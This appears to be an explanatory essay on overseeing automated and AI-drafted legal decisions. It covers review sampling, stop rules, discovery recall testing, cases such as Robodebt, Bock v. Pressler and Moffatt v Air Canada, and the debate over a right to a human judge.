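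A veto window is the time between the program finishing a document and sending it, and it has to be long enough for the monitor to do the review. Suppose the software flags 150 letters a month, which is seven or eight each working day, and each takes 20 minutes to review. The monitor needs about two and a half hours a day, but a one-hour window allows time for only three letters. The firm should therefore hold flagged letters until someone has read them, which puts a human in the loop for those letters, and use the veto window for unflagged letters. The window should pause while the office is closed.

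Sampling means reviewing some letters chosen at random, including unflagged ones. It's the only one of these tools that can reveal a kind of mistake nobody thought of. The choice has to be random because a lawyer who picks the letters will tend to choose the interesting ones.

A stop rule sets in advance which results will make the firm halt the system or return to approving every letter. One letter demanding money from the wrong person might be enough, while small errors in interest might need to reach a certain number. Without such a rule, the partners have to decide after a bad week, when clients are waiting and halting the system is expensive. The rule should also name who will trace and correct the letters already sent.

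### What disclosure has taught lawyers about sampling

Lawyers have monitored software used in disclosure, called discovery in the United States, for more than ten years. In disclosure, each side in a lawsuit must hand over the relevant documents it holds, which can include millions of emails. In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program uses their choices to find other relevant ones.

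*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, explains the most common version, continuous active learning. The program ranks all the documents, people read the highest-ranked ones, and the program uses each decision to rank the rest again. This continues until few relevant documents turn up. By then, a person has read everything the firm will hand over, except some attachments, but nobody has read the lowest-ranked documents.

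Lawyers call these unread documents the discard pile or null set. They can check it by reading a random sample, which is known as an elusion test. Part II of ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size* explains the practical advantages of this test over sampling the whole collection. If relevant documents are rare, lawyers who sample the whole collection may have to read a great many irrelevant ones to get a useful estimate. The proportion of relevant documents among the discards is also easy to understand.

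Relevant documents can also be lost when a reviewer reads them and marks them irrelevant. The ACEDS article on elusion illustrates this with an invented collection of five million documents.

| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Size of sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
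| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The most important measure is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. A lawyer who samples only the discards assumes the reviewers' decisions are correct, so recall appears to be 250,000 ÷ (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 ÷ (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000), or 37%.

Those reviewers are unusually bad, since 40% of what they marked irrelevant was relevant. But Keeling and colleagues found a large gap between reported and measured recall, the share of relevant documents found, in a real review of 45,004 documents from opioid lawsuits. A team of 24 people using active learning spent 1,123 hours on the review. The software reported 100% recall because a sample of the discarded documents contained nothing relevant. When an expert checked a random sample of the entire collection,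 recall was 64%. A generative AI tool achieved 88% recall with 18 hours of one lawyer's time, although it also selected more irrelevant documents.

The expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the 64% could be about ten points too high or too low. He also later changed some of his answers, so he wasn't a perfect standard. But neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the gap between 64% and 100%. That gap also weakens the case for having people read everything. At the team's pace, reading a million documents would take about 25,000 hours, and the result might still be poor.

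A stricter method is available in the order signed by Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a US case about chicken prices. Grossman, who oversaw disclosure in the case for the court, wrote the protocol. It works like this:

1. The lawyers draw 500 documents at random from those marked relevant, 500 from those a person marked irrelevant, and 2,000 from those nobody read.
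2. They mix the 3,000 together and remove every sign of where each came from.
3. A lawyer who knows the case classifies them all without seeing the earlier decisions.
4. The lawyers estimate recall, using the same calculation as in the table.
5. The other side sees the results and any relevant documents that the review had missed.
6. If a substantial number of important documents are still missing, the review continues and the lawyers repeat the test.

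Recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review under the order, but recall alone doesn't show that a review was adequate, because missing one decisive email can be worse than missing a thousand copies of a newsletter. The blind check is the cleverest part, because a reviewer who knows that a colleague has rejected a document is likely to reject it too.

Courts have since used this method when the parties disagree. In a 2025 case about insulin prices, a company wanted its sample to exclude documents that had been through quality control. Judge Singh ordered it to sample the full collection, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). The opponents also wanted a fixed stopping point, with reviewers pausing for testing once successive batches contained 10% or fewer relevant documents. Singh preferred to let the company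 decide when to stop as the work progressed, and accepted its promise to aim for recall of at least 70%. The method remains contentious. In July 2026, the parties in another US case were still arguing about how to validate a review, according to their *Joint Status Report* (2026).

In disclosure, a stop rule determines when people may stop looking, while for outgoing letters it determines when the program must stop sending. The lesson about sampling applies to both. If the debt-collecting firm samples only the letters nobody read, it will learn how well its flags catch bad letters but not how many bad letters its lawyers approved. It should mix some approved letters into the sample and have another lawyer check them without knowing which ones were approved.

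*Unlocking the E-Discovery TAR Blackbox* sets out guidelines whose principles are meant to suit later forms of AI too. Cameron seems right, though, that sampling works in disclosure because every document gets a yes or a no, and that a summary or a chronology can't be checked that way. A firm can still sample demand letters if it defines a serious error narrowly, for example as the wrong debtor, the wrong amount, the wrong deadline or a debt already paid. A brief has no equally short list of serious errors, which is another reason to keep a human in the loop.

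### What different amounts of review achieve

Suppose a firm sends 1,000 letters a month, and 4% of the drafts, or 40 letters, contain a serious error. A lawyer spends 20 minutes reviewing each letter and catches 75% of these errors, which the firm corrects before the letters go out. These figures are assumed, and a real firm would have to measure its own.

The number of flawed letters that still go out is:

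*flawed letters left = N × e × (1 − s × c)*

*N* is the number of letters, *e* is the error rate, *s* is the share of the flawed letters that the lawyer reviews, and *c* is the catch rate. The hours are the number of letters reviewed multiplied by 20 and divided by 60.

| Plan | Letters reviewed | *s* | Hours | Flawed letters left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every letter | 1,000 | 100% | 333 | 10 |
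| Review flagged letters that include half the flawed ones | 150 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Review and correct a random sample | 100 | 10% | 33 | About 37 |
| Review nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 | 40 |

With flags, for instance, the number of flawed letters missed is 1,000 × 0.04 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.75) = 25. The lawyer finds the other 15 in 50 hours, or one every three hours and twenty minutes. Reviewing the other 850 letters would find 15 more but take another 283 hours, or about 19 hours for each flawed letter found. That could be worth it if a flawed letter makes somebody lose their home, but probably isn't if the debtor only has to phone and complain.

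Of the 25 flawed letters that remained, 20 had no flag, and the lawyer had read and approved the other five. Sampling only the unread letters would miss those five, and elusion tests in disclosure have the same flaw.

The formula also shows that reading every letter quickly can take longer and leave more flawed letters than reading only the flagged ones carefully. If the firm allows five minutes per letter and the catch rate falls to 30%, reviewing all 1,000 takes 83 hours and leaves 28 flawed letters. Careful review of the flagged letters alone takes 50 hours and leaves fewer. The 30% is another assumption, but the quick review would leave fewer flawed letters only if its catch rate stayed above 37.5%.

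### What a clean sample proves

Reviewing a random sample of 100 letters is meant to measure the error rate, and it corrects few of the errors in the month's letters. With the assumed figures, the lawyer would find about three serious errors in the sample. Dividing three by the 75% catch rate gives an estimate of four, or 4%.

If the lawyer finds no errors in a sample of 100 letters, there may still be errors in the rest. Suppose the true error rate were 3% and the lawyer never missed an error. The chance of finding 100 clean letters in a row would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5%. A clean sample of 100 therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

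However, the lawyer misses some errors, so the 3% limit applies only to errors the lawyer would notice. With a catch rate of 75%, the limit on all serious errors is 3% ÷ 0.75, or 4%. After a clean sample, the firm could therefore still be sending nearly 40 flawed letters a month. To show that the rate is below 1%, the lawyer would have to review about 400 letters without finding a serious error, which would take 133 hours.

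People often choose sample sizes by habit. According to Part I of ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size*, disclosure lawyers tend to use a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of 2% to 5%, regardless of their data. A firm should start from the error rate it could tolerate and work out how many letters it needs to check to rule out a higher rate.

The same arithmetic helps set a stop rule. Suppose the firm halts the system if the lawyer finds five or more serious errors in the monthly sample of 100. If the true rate stays at 4%, chance alone will trigger the rule in about 18% of months. If the rate triples to 12%, the firm will halt the system about 95% of the time. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real problems.

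All this assumes the sample is random, the lawyer's catch rate stays at 75%, and the software doesn't change. An update from the supplier can make last month's sample useless, so the firm should draw a new sample after each update.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

The arithmetic holds only if the reviewer reads the draft. One sign of rubber-stamping is approving a document in less time than it takes to read. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, so a 400-word letter takes about 100 seconds, not counting time spent on the invoice.

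The best-documented example, which did not involve generative AI, is the US law firm Pressler & Pressler. It used software and non-lawyers to prepare debt claims for a single lawyer to approve. According to *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler LLP* (2017), computer records showed that he had the file on a debtor named Daniel Bock open for four seconds. That day he approved 663 claims and rejected 10.

In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, the judge did not object to the automation but held that the firm broke the law by suing without proper review by a lawyer. He acknowledged that reasonable people might disagree about what reasonable review involves, but added that "a four-second scan is not it". Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports that, after an appeal, the court also found that the lack of real involvement by a lawyer was a concrete enough injury for Bock to sue over.

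A lawyer who spent ten minutes studying the finished claim might still not have discovered a wrong balance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and Federal Trade Commission (2015), which supported Bock, described how the firm's programs searched for missing data, bad addresses, bankruptcies and deaths. The agencies found nothing in the court record to suggest that any step checked whether the amounts were right. Logs should therefore show whether the reviewer opened the underlying documents as well as how long the draft was on screen, although a reviewer can open a document without reading it.

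A lack of edits is another sign, but it's ambiguous. Young told Thomas that lawyers at Garfield.Law comparatively rarely change anything, and concluded that the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He could be right, since a person can spoil a correct letter, but to support his conclusion, someone would have to separately measure the errors the lawyers miss.

A firm that knows its error rate can estimate how many corrections to expect. With the assumed figures, a lawyer who reviews 200 letters should find about six serious errors. The chance of finding none is around 0.2%, so a month without corrections would need an explanation.

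Never rejecting a draft is suspicious for the same reason, but a few rejections prove little. Pressler's lawyer rejected ten claims on the day he spent four seconds reviewing Bock's. A reviewer can reject drafts with obvious faults, such as a blank address, and approve the rest unread.

Planting errors is the most direct way to test a reviewer. The firm puts letters with known mistakes into the queue and counts how many the reviewer finds. The mistakes should resemble real ones, and the software must prevent those letters from being sent. Staff should know that the firm does this, but not when. For briefs, it's safer to use old files than to plant a false citation in a brief that is about to be filed.

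If a lawyer finds 15 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, so the firm should combine several months of results before relying on the figure. Rubber-stamping shows up much sooner, because a lawyer with a 75% catch rate would miss five planted errors in a row only about once in a thousand times.

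## Legal decisions no one reviews individually, and who is in command

Human reviewers cost money and miss some errors, and the law no longer requires them for certain routine decisions. A fee notice, a benefit decision or a court order can then take effect before anyone has looked at it. When humans are out of the loop, the people affected depend on how well someone runs the whole system and on whether they can reach a human afterwards.

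### Where the law already allows it

Germany has allowed fully automated official decisions since 1 January 2017, when section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act took effect, according to the legal scholars Ludwigs and Velling. The current text, in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows such decisions only if another legal provision permits automation for that type of decision and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice between several lawful outcomes, such as whether to close a noisy bar or only shorten its hours. A margin of assessment is a judgement that courts largely leave to the authority, such as the mark for an exam answer.

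Broadcasting fees fit these conditions because nearly every German household owes the same amount. Regional broadcasters can issue fee notices without human involvement under *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, again only where no discretion or margin of assessment exists. The Landtag Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, paired its version of section 35a with a requirement that authorities using automation consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automated process would miss.

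German courts also automate payment orders. A creditor states the claim on a form, and the court's computer checks the form but not whether the debt exists. The order must state that the court has not checked this. The debtor has two weeks to object, without giving reasons, and after an objection either side can take the dispute to a judge. If the debtor doesn't object, the creditor can obtain an enforcement order, which the debtor has another two weeks to contest. The EU's order for cross-border debts works similarly. Article 8 of Regulation 1896/2006 lets a court examine the application automatically, and the debtor has 30 days to oppose the order. Both procedures treat silence as agreement, even though the debtor may have moved house and never seen the order.

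The UK has an older and broader rule for benefits. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* (text current to 1 August 2026) allows decisions to be made by an official or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The section covers universal credit, the state pension and child support, among others, and has no exception for discretionary decisions. It makes an official responsible for running the computer but doesn't require anyone to read the computer's decisions, so in effect it requires a human in command.

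The government uses this power less than it could, at least by its own account. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions denies making automated decisions and says it automates only rule-based processing steps. A claimant would struggle to check this, because an automated step that calculates income may determine the outcome. Lawyers could also challenge a decision that section 2 permits. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, argues that an authority without human oversight may be unlawfully delegating its power or "fettering" its discretion, which means applying a fixed rule without considering exceptions.

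Austria has gone further than Germany. Its lower house voted on 23 September 2026 to let authorities issue written decisions entirely by fixed rules or AI, and the upper house approved the law on 8 October, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). Ministries can choose by regulation which types of case to automate, without a separate Act for each, according to Cornelißen's *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (2026). Decisions that involve discretion can also be automated because, according to the law's explanatory notes, an authority can settle in advance how to exercise it. Whoever writes the instructions then exercises the discretion, possibly years before the case arises.

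Bavaria's parliament has also opened discretionary decisions to AI, according to the weekly Bayerische Staatszeitung. The state government suggests starting with subsidies, public contracts, market permits and simple building permits. The Greens called the law a blank cheque. Florian Herrmann, the minister responsible, replied that human officials also make decisions that courts overturn.

### What happened when such systems went wrong

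The best-documented failure is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. A computer applied a bad rule, with no generative AI involved. Benefit claimants reported their income every fortnight, and their entitlement depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The scheme took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their income in each fortnight.

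Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost the job, and claimed benefits from January to June while correctly reporting no income. Averaging the year's income gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000. Officials used to ask employers for records when the figures disagreed, but Robodebt made claimants disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips several years old. If they didn't, the system could calculate a debt from the average.

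Deanna Amato brought a test case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that averaging alone couldn't establish her debt. Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million, which it agreed to repay. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

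A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Holmes heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. The commission also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled against averaging in several cases. The department neither appealed nor stopped using it, and the tribunal didn't publish those rulings, so few other claimants learned of them.

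Having a lawyer or official approve each debt letter would have helped only if that person could reject the rule behind it. In the 2015 pilot, staff processed cases manually and still used averaging. The main failure was one of command. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, but it could penalise only those who still worked in the public service.

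In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), by contrast, the taxpayer wanted to rely on what the computer had sent. Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax official entered details into a template, and the system sent a letter that the official hadn't read. The letter appeared to accept about A$839,000 as full payment, including interest. Pintarich paid, but the tax office then asked for more interest and said the letter was a mistake.

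Two of the three appeal judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion and then express it. The official had never concluded that Pintarich could keep the interest, so there was no decision, even though the letter appeared to promise one. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to adapt to automated systems and that people must be able to rely on official letters.

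Under the majority's reasoning, an authority could disown a favourable automated letter because nobody had thought about it, and someone who received an unfavourable one might have no "decision" to challenge in court. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act avoids these problems for benefits by treating the computer's result as a decision.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that customers could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found negligent misrepresentation, because Air Canada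 had taken too little care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

Moffatt's case involved a small sum and a tribunal whose rulings don't bind courts. Still, a law firm that lets a chatbot tell clients about deadlines should expect a similar argument. Austrian authorities should expect one too, since according to Cornelißen they may now use chatbots to give people the procedural guidance the law entitles them to.

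| Case | Human involvement | Who answered for the error |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Officials chose the rule, but nobody checked many of the individual debts | The government repaid the money and compensated claimants, and some officials faced disciplinary findings |
| *Pintarich* | An official entered details, but didn't read the letter | Mostly the taxpayer, because the letter didn't bind the tax office |
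| *Moffatt* | Nobody reviewed the chatbot's answer | The airline |

Neither the software's designers nor the junior staff who operated it had to pay in any of these cases. The organisation paid in two of them, and in the third it avoided responsibility because the judges found that there had been no decision. Austria's law leaves a similar question open. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that the Green politician Süleyman Zorba objected during the debate that the law doesn't settle who is responsible for mistakes.

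### What being in command requires

On 9 October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary in England and Wales set out its own version of command in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The statement doesn't permit the kind of automation that Austria does, but most of its elements would suit an agency or firm that permits it.

A system first needs a named owner with the authority to refuse it. For English judges, the owner is a steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI, currently Sir Colin Birss. The group oversees development, testing and use. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, it must assess legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new product or new use goes ahead. New uses need assessment because a chatbot that tidies a judge's prose can also propose a verdict.

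The owner then has to say what the system is for. English judges may not use AI to determine the outcome of a case or to replace their own reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Pilots have used AI for lower-risk work such as transcription, summaries, redaction and chronologies. The courts service, HMCTS (2026), plans similar uses and promises that AI won't replace judicial decisions.

Some of the permitted tasks, such as building a chronology, come close to the forbidden ones because the program chooses what to leave out. The list can't settle such cases, so the steering group will have to decide them.

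The judiciary's pilots tested AI tools before adoption, examining how reliable they were, how much checking they needed and how they handled sensitive material, according to Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. These are good questions, but outsiders need the answers too. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns* reports that the lawyer and researcher Holli Sargeant found 45 AI tools in use or development in UK civil and family justice and advice services, of which only seven had any public evaluation.

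Austria's law requires a documented test phase before an authority can issue automated decisions. The explanatory notes say that systems that keep learning while in use will usually be unsuitable, and that a system must be tested and approved again each time it is adjusted to a new law or court ruling. Even a small test of Robodebt, comparing the averaged figures with the payslips of a few hundred people with irregular work, would have shown how often the method produced a false debt.

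English judges must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, which puts a human in the loop as well as in command. They may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to a business standard and have no web access.

The rule on outputs is hard to apply literally. Verifying a transcript of a five-hour hearing means listening for five hours, so judges will probably check only the passages that matter or that somebody disputes. It would be better to set a rule in advance for which passages need checking than to rely on a duty that people can't fully perform.

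An agency that lets a system decide alone needs limits on sums and disputed cases, like those of the debt-collecting firm. It might also restrict the system to records that another authority has already confirmed. The software should enforce these limits, because a written policy won't stop the system from sending a batch of letters that violates them.

**Logs, audits and incident reports.** The steering group also provides a route for escalating concerns, and the judiciary will review its approach as it gains experience. An organisation that copied only these features would still have to decide what to record and who must report what. A log should record the data, software version and rule used for each decision. Without these records, an agency that discovers a mistake can't find the other people affected.

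Audits cover decisions that nobody has complained about. In Austria, caseworkers are expected to check samples instead of every decision. Incident reports should come from staff, affected people and especially courts and tribunals. Carney's rulings were reports of this kind. A working system would have required someone senior to read the first one and explain in writing why averaging should continue.

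Someone must have the power to suspend the system on the day a problem appears, without asking the supplier or waiting for the next committee meeting. The Austrian law requires authorities to be able to intervene in a case, which Cornelißen takes to mean stopping it and passing it to a person while that is still technically possible. The power to suspend is only realistic if enough trained staff remain to do the work, because an agency that has dismissed them all can't stop the software without also stopping the benefits.

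Relying on suppliers also weakens human command. ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default?* summarises a report by Natalie Byrom, who argues that courts and government increasingly depend on private technology by default in family cases.

Human command also has to cover tools that nobody formally adopted. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) notes that informal use by judges and practitioners falls outside any design or pilot process. The ban on unapproved tools should help, and judges can use Microsoft Copilot as an approved alternative. But a steering group still can't test, log or suspend a tool if it doesn't know the tool is being used.

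### What command can't do for one person

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 automated decisions a year and 1% are wrong. The people in command may reasonably consider this an excellent result, especially if human officials were wrong 3% of the time. But 1,000 people still receive a wrong decision, and improving the system next year won't help those who need money to pay this month's rent.

These people need a way to have a human replace the decision. Under Austria's new law, they can object within two weeks without giving reasons. The automated decision then lapses, and a person has to make a new one. This is stronger than an ordinary appeal because those who object don't have to work out what the computer did wrong or live with the decision in the meantime. Every automated decision must also be labelled as fully automated, so people know they can object.

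The protection has gaps. It doesn't cover automated fines, which keep their existing appeal routes. Two weeks is short for someone who is ill or away. The official who makes the new decision may also use the same wrong data and repeat the mistake. A useful appeal has to let the official consider new evidence and depart from the original calculation.

Most people also don't complain. If one in ten of the 1,000 people objects and the officials correct every mistake, 900 wrong decisions remain. Appeals therefore depend on the agency being in command of the system. When an objection succeeds, the agency has to consider that others may be affected, search its logs for similar cases and reopen them without waiting for each person to write.

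Austria's authorities will be able to cancel or change an automated decision on their own initiative within two months, which could help. Zorba objects that people then can't rely on the decisions they receive. This is a fair concern when the correction takes something away, as Pintarich would probably agree. One solution would be to let authorities correct mistakes in the person's favour at any time, but allow only a short period for corrections against that person.

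Data protection law already lets many people ask for a human to review an automated decision after it is made. A general right to have a human decide in the first place would go much further.

### Whether people have a right to a human decision

The case for full automation begins with people who get little or nothing from the present system. Sir Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, notes in *AI, Judges and Judgement* that more than 60,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court at the end of 2022, and that many people can't afford a lawyer. An automated procedure could be cheap enough for a tenant to use to recover a £300 deposit, which few would pursue if it meant a year's wait and a day off work.

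Consistency is another attraction. Buckland cites a study of American asylum cases in which one judge accepted 5% of Colombian applicants and another 88%. Differences in the cases might explain some of this gap, but surely not all of it. A program that applies the same rule to everybody would at least stop the result from depending on which judge an applicant happens to get.

It would also repeat its mistakes just as consistently. Buckland warns that a system trained on past asylum decisions could learn a prejudice against applicants from one country, apply it to new cases, and then learn from those decisions too. An automated mistake can also affect more cases than one prejudiced judge hears, as when Robodebt applied one wrong assumption across a whole country.

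In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposes a blind contest in which experts compare a program's judicial opinions with those of human judges. If the program's opinions persuade the experts at least as well as the average judge's, he sees no good reason to refuse to let it serve as a judge. In his view, what goes on inside the program doesn't matter, just as patients care more about whether a treatment works than how.

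No program could have entered the contest when Volokh wrote this, but programs now can. In the GPT-5 experiment mentioned earlier, the model applied the law correctly more often than professional judges did. This makes the objection that AI can't judge well enough much weaker for ordinary legal questions. But a program can also argue persuasively for the wrong side, so Volokh's contest would need cases with known answers as well as expert readers.

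Aziz Huq, also an American law professor, examined the opposing claim in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq points out that human officials can be inaccurate, biased and opaque, the same faults people object to in algorithms, and that nobody can inspect an official's brain. Huq concludes that the case for a right to a human decision is weak, and instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality.

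Huq is persuasive on the double standard, but the alternative right, to a well-calibrated machine, is harder to use than a right to a human judge, whose presence anyone can confirm. A claimant can't tell from a letter whether the machine was well calibrated. They would need published tests, which most of the tools in Sargeant's survey don't have.

Supporters of a human decision usually appeal to fair-trial rights. Farooqui argues in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights already implies a human judge, since its drafters in 1950 could not have imagined any other kind. The scholar Marcin Górski adds that a program can't be independent in the way a judge is, because whoever builds it still controls it. Europe's bar associations and a UN expert on judicial independence have called for access to a human judge. Scottish Legal News' *Lord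 Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports that Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, accepts AI for managing documents but thinks it should never replace humans in judging.

No European court has yet ruled on an AI judge, so Farooqui's reading of Article 6 is a prediction. One supporting argument, that an algorithmic judge couldn't explain its decisions in ordinary language, is weaker now because current models do this fluently, although their explanations may not reflect how they reached the answer. Górski's point about control seems stronger. If a government is a party to a case and also chooses, configures and updates the program that decides it, the other side has good reason to worry even if the program is accurate.

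Farooqui's proposed right is also less demanding than it sounds, because it would allow human judges either to make final decisions or to "superintend" them. Depending on what "superintend" means, a judge who monitors a stream of automated rulings and can stop any of them might satisfy it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment under the same laws. A judge who sends a defendant to prison could, in principle, be tried under those laws one day, but a program never could, however accurate it became. This argument is convincing for prison sentences and for taking children from their parents. It's less convincing for a parking fine, where most people would happily give up having a judge who is subject to the same laws in exchange for a quick and correct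 answer.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the public to rate the fairness of imaginary legal proceedings. Participants rated human judges as fairer than AI ones, but the gap shrank when the AI held a hearing or gave reasons that people could follow. Doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than any feeling that a machine couldn't understand them. The results suggest that some people would prefer an AI judge that holds a hearing to a human judge who doesn't, though people who lose a real case may react differently from people rating an imaginary one.

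This comparison matters most in small cases. Court staff have to rush through the Los Angeles debtors' files, so these debtors barely get a human decision. An automated check of every file might be an improvement for them. But automation would also make it cheaper for creditors to sue, and a faster procedure doesn't help a debtor who never opens the letter. The savings would help such debtors only if the court spent some of the money on reaching people who don't reply.

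Automating only approvals would avoid much of the dispute. Austrian law, following the example of the country's existing family allowance, lets authorities grant some benefits without an application when they already have the necessary data. A system could approve clear cases immediately and send every proposed refusal to an official. People who now miss out because they never apply would receive the money, and nobody would lose a benefit without a human looking at the case. Mistaken payments would still cost the state money, and it would need a fair way to recover them, with a person checking each debt before the state demands repayment.
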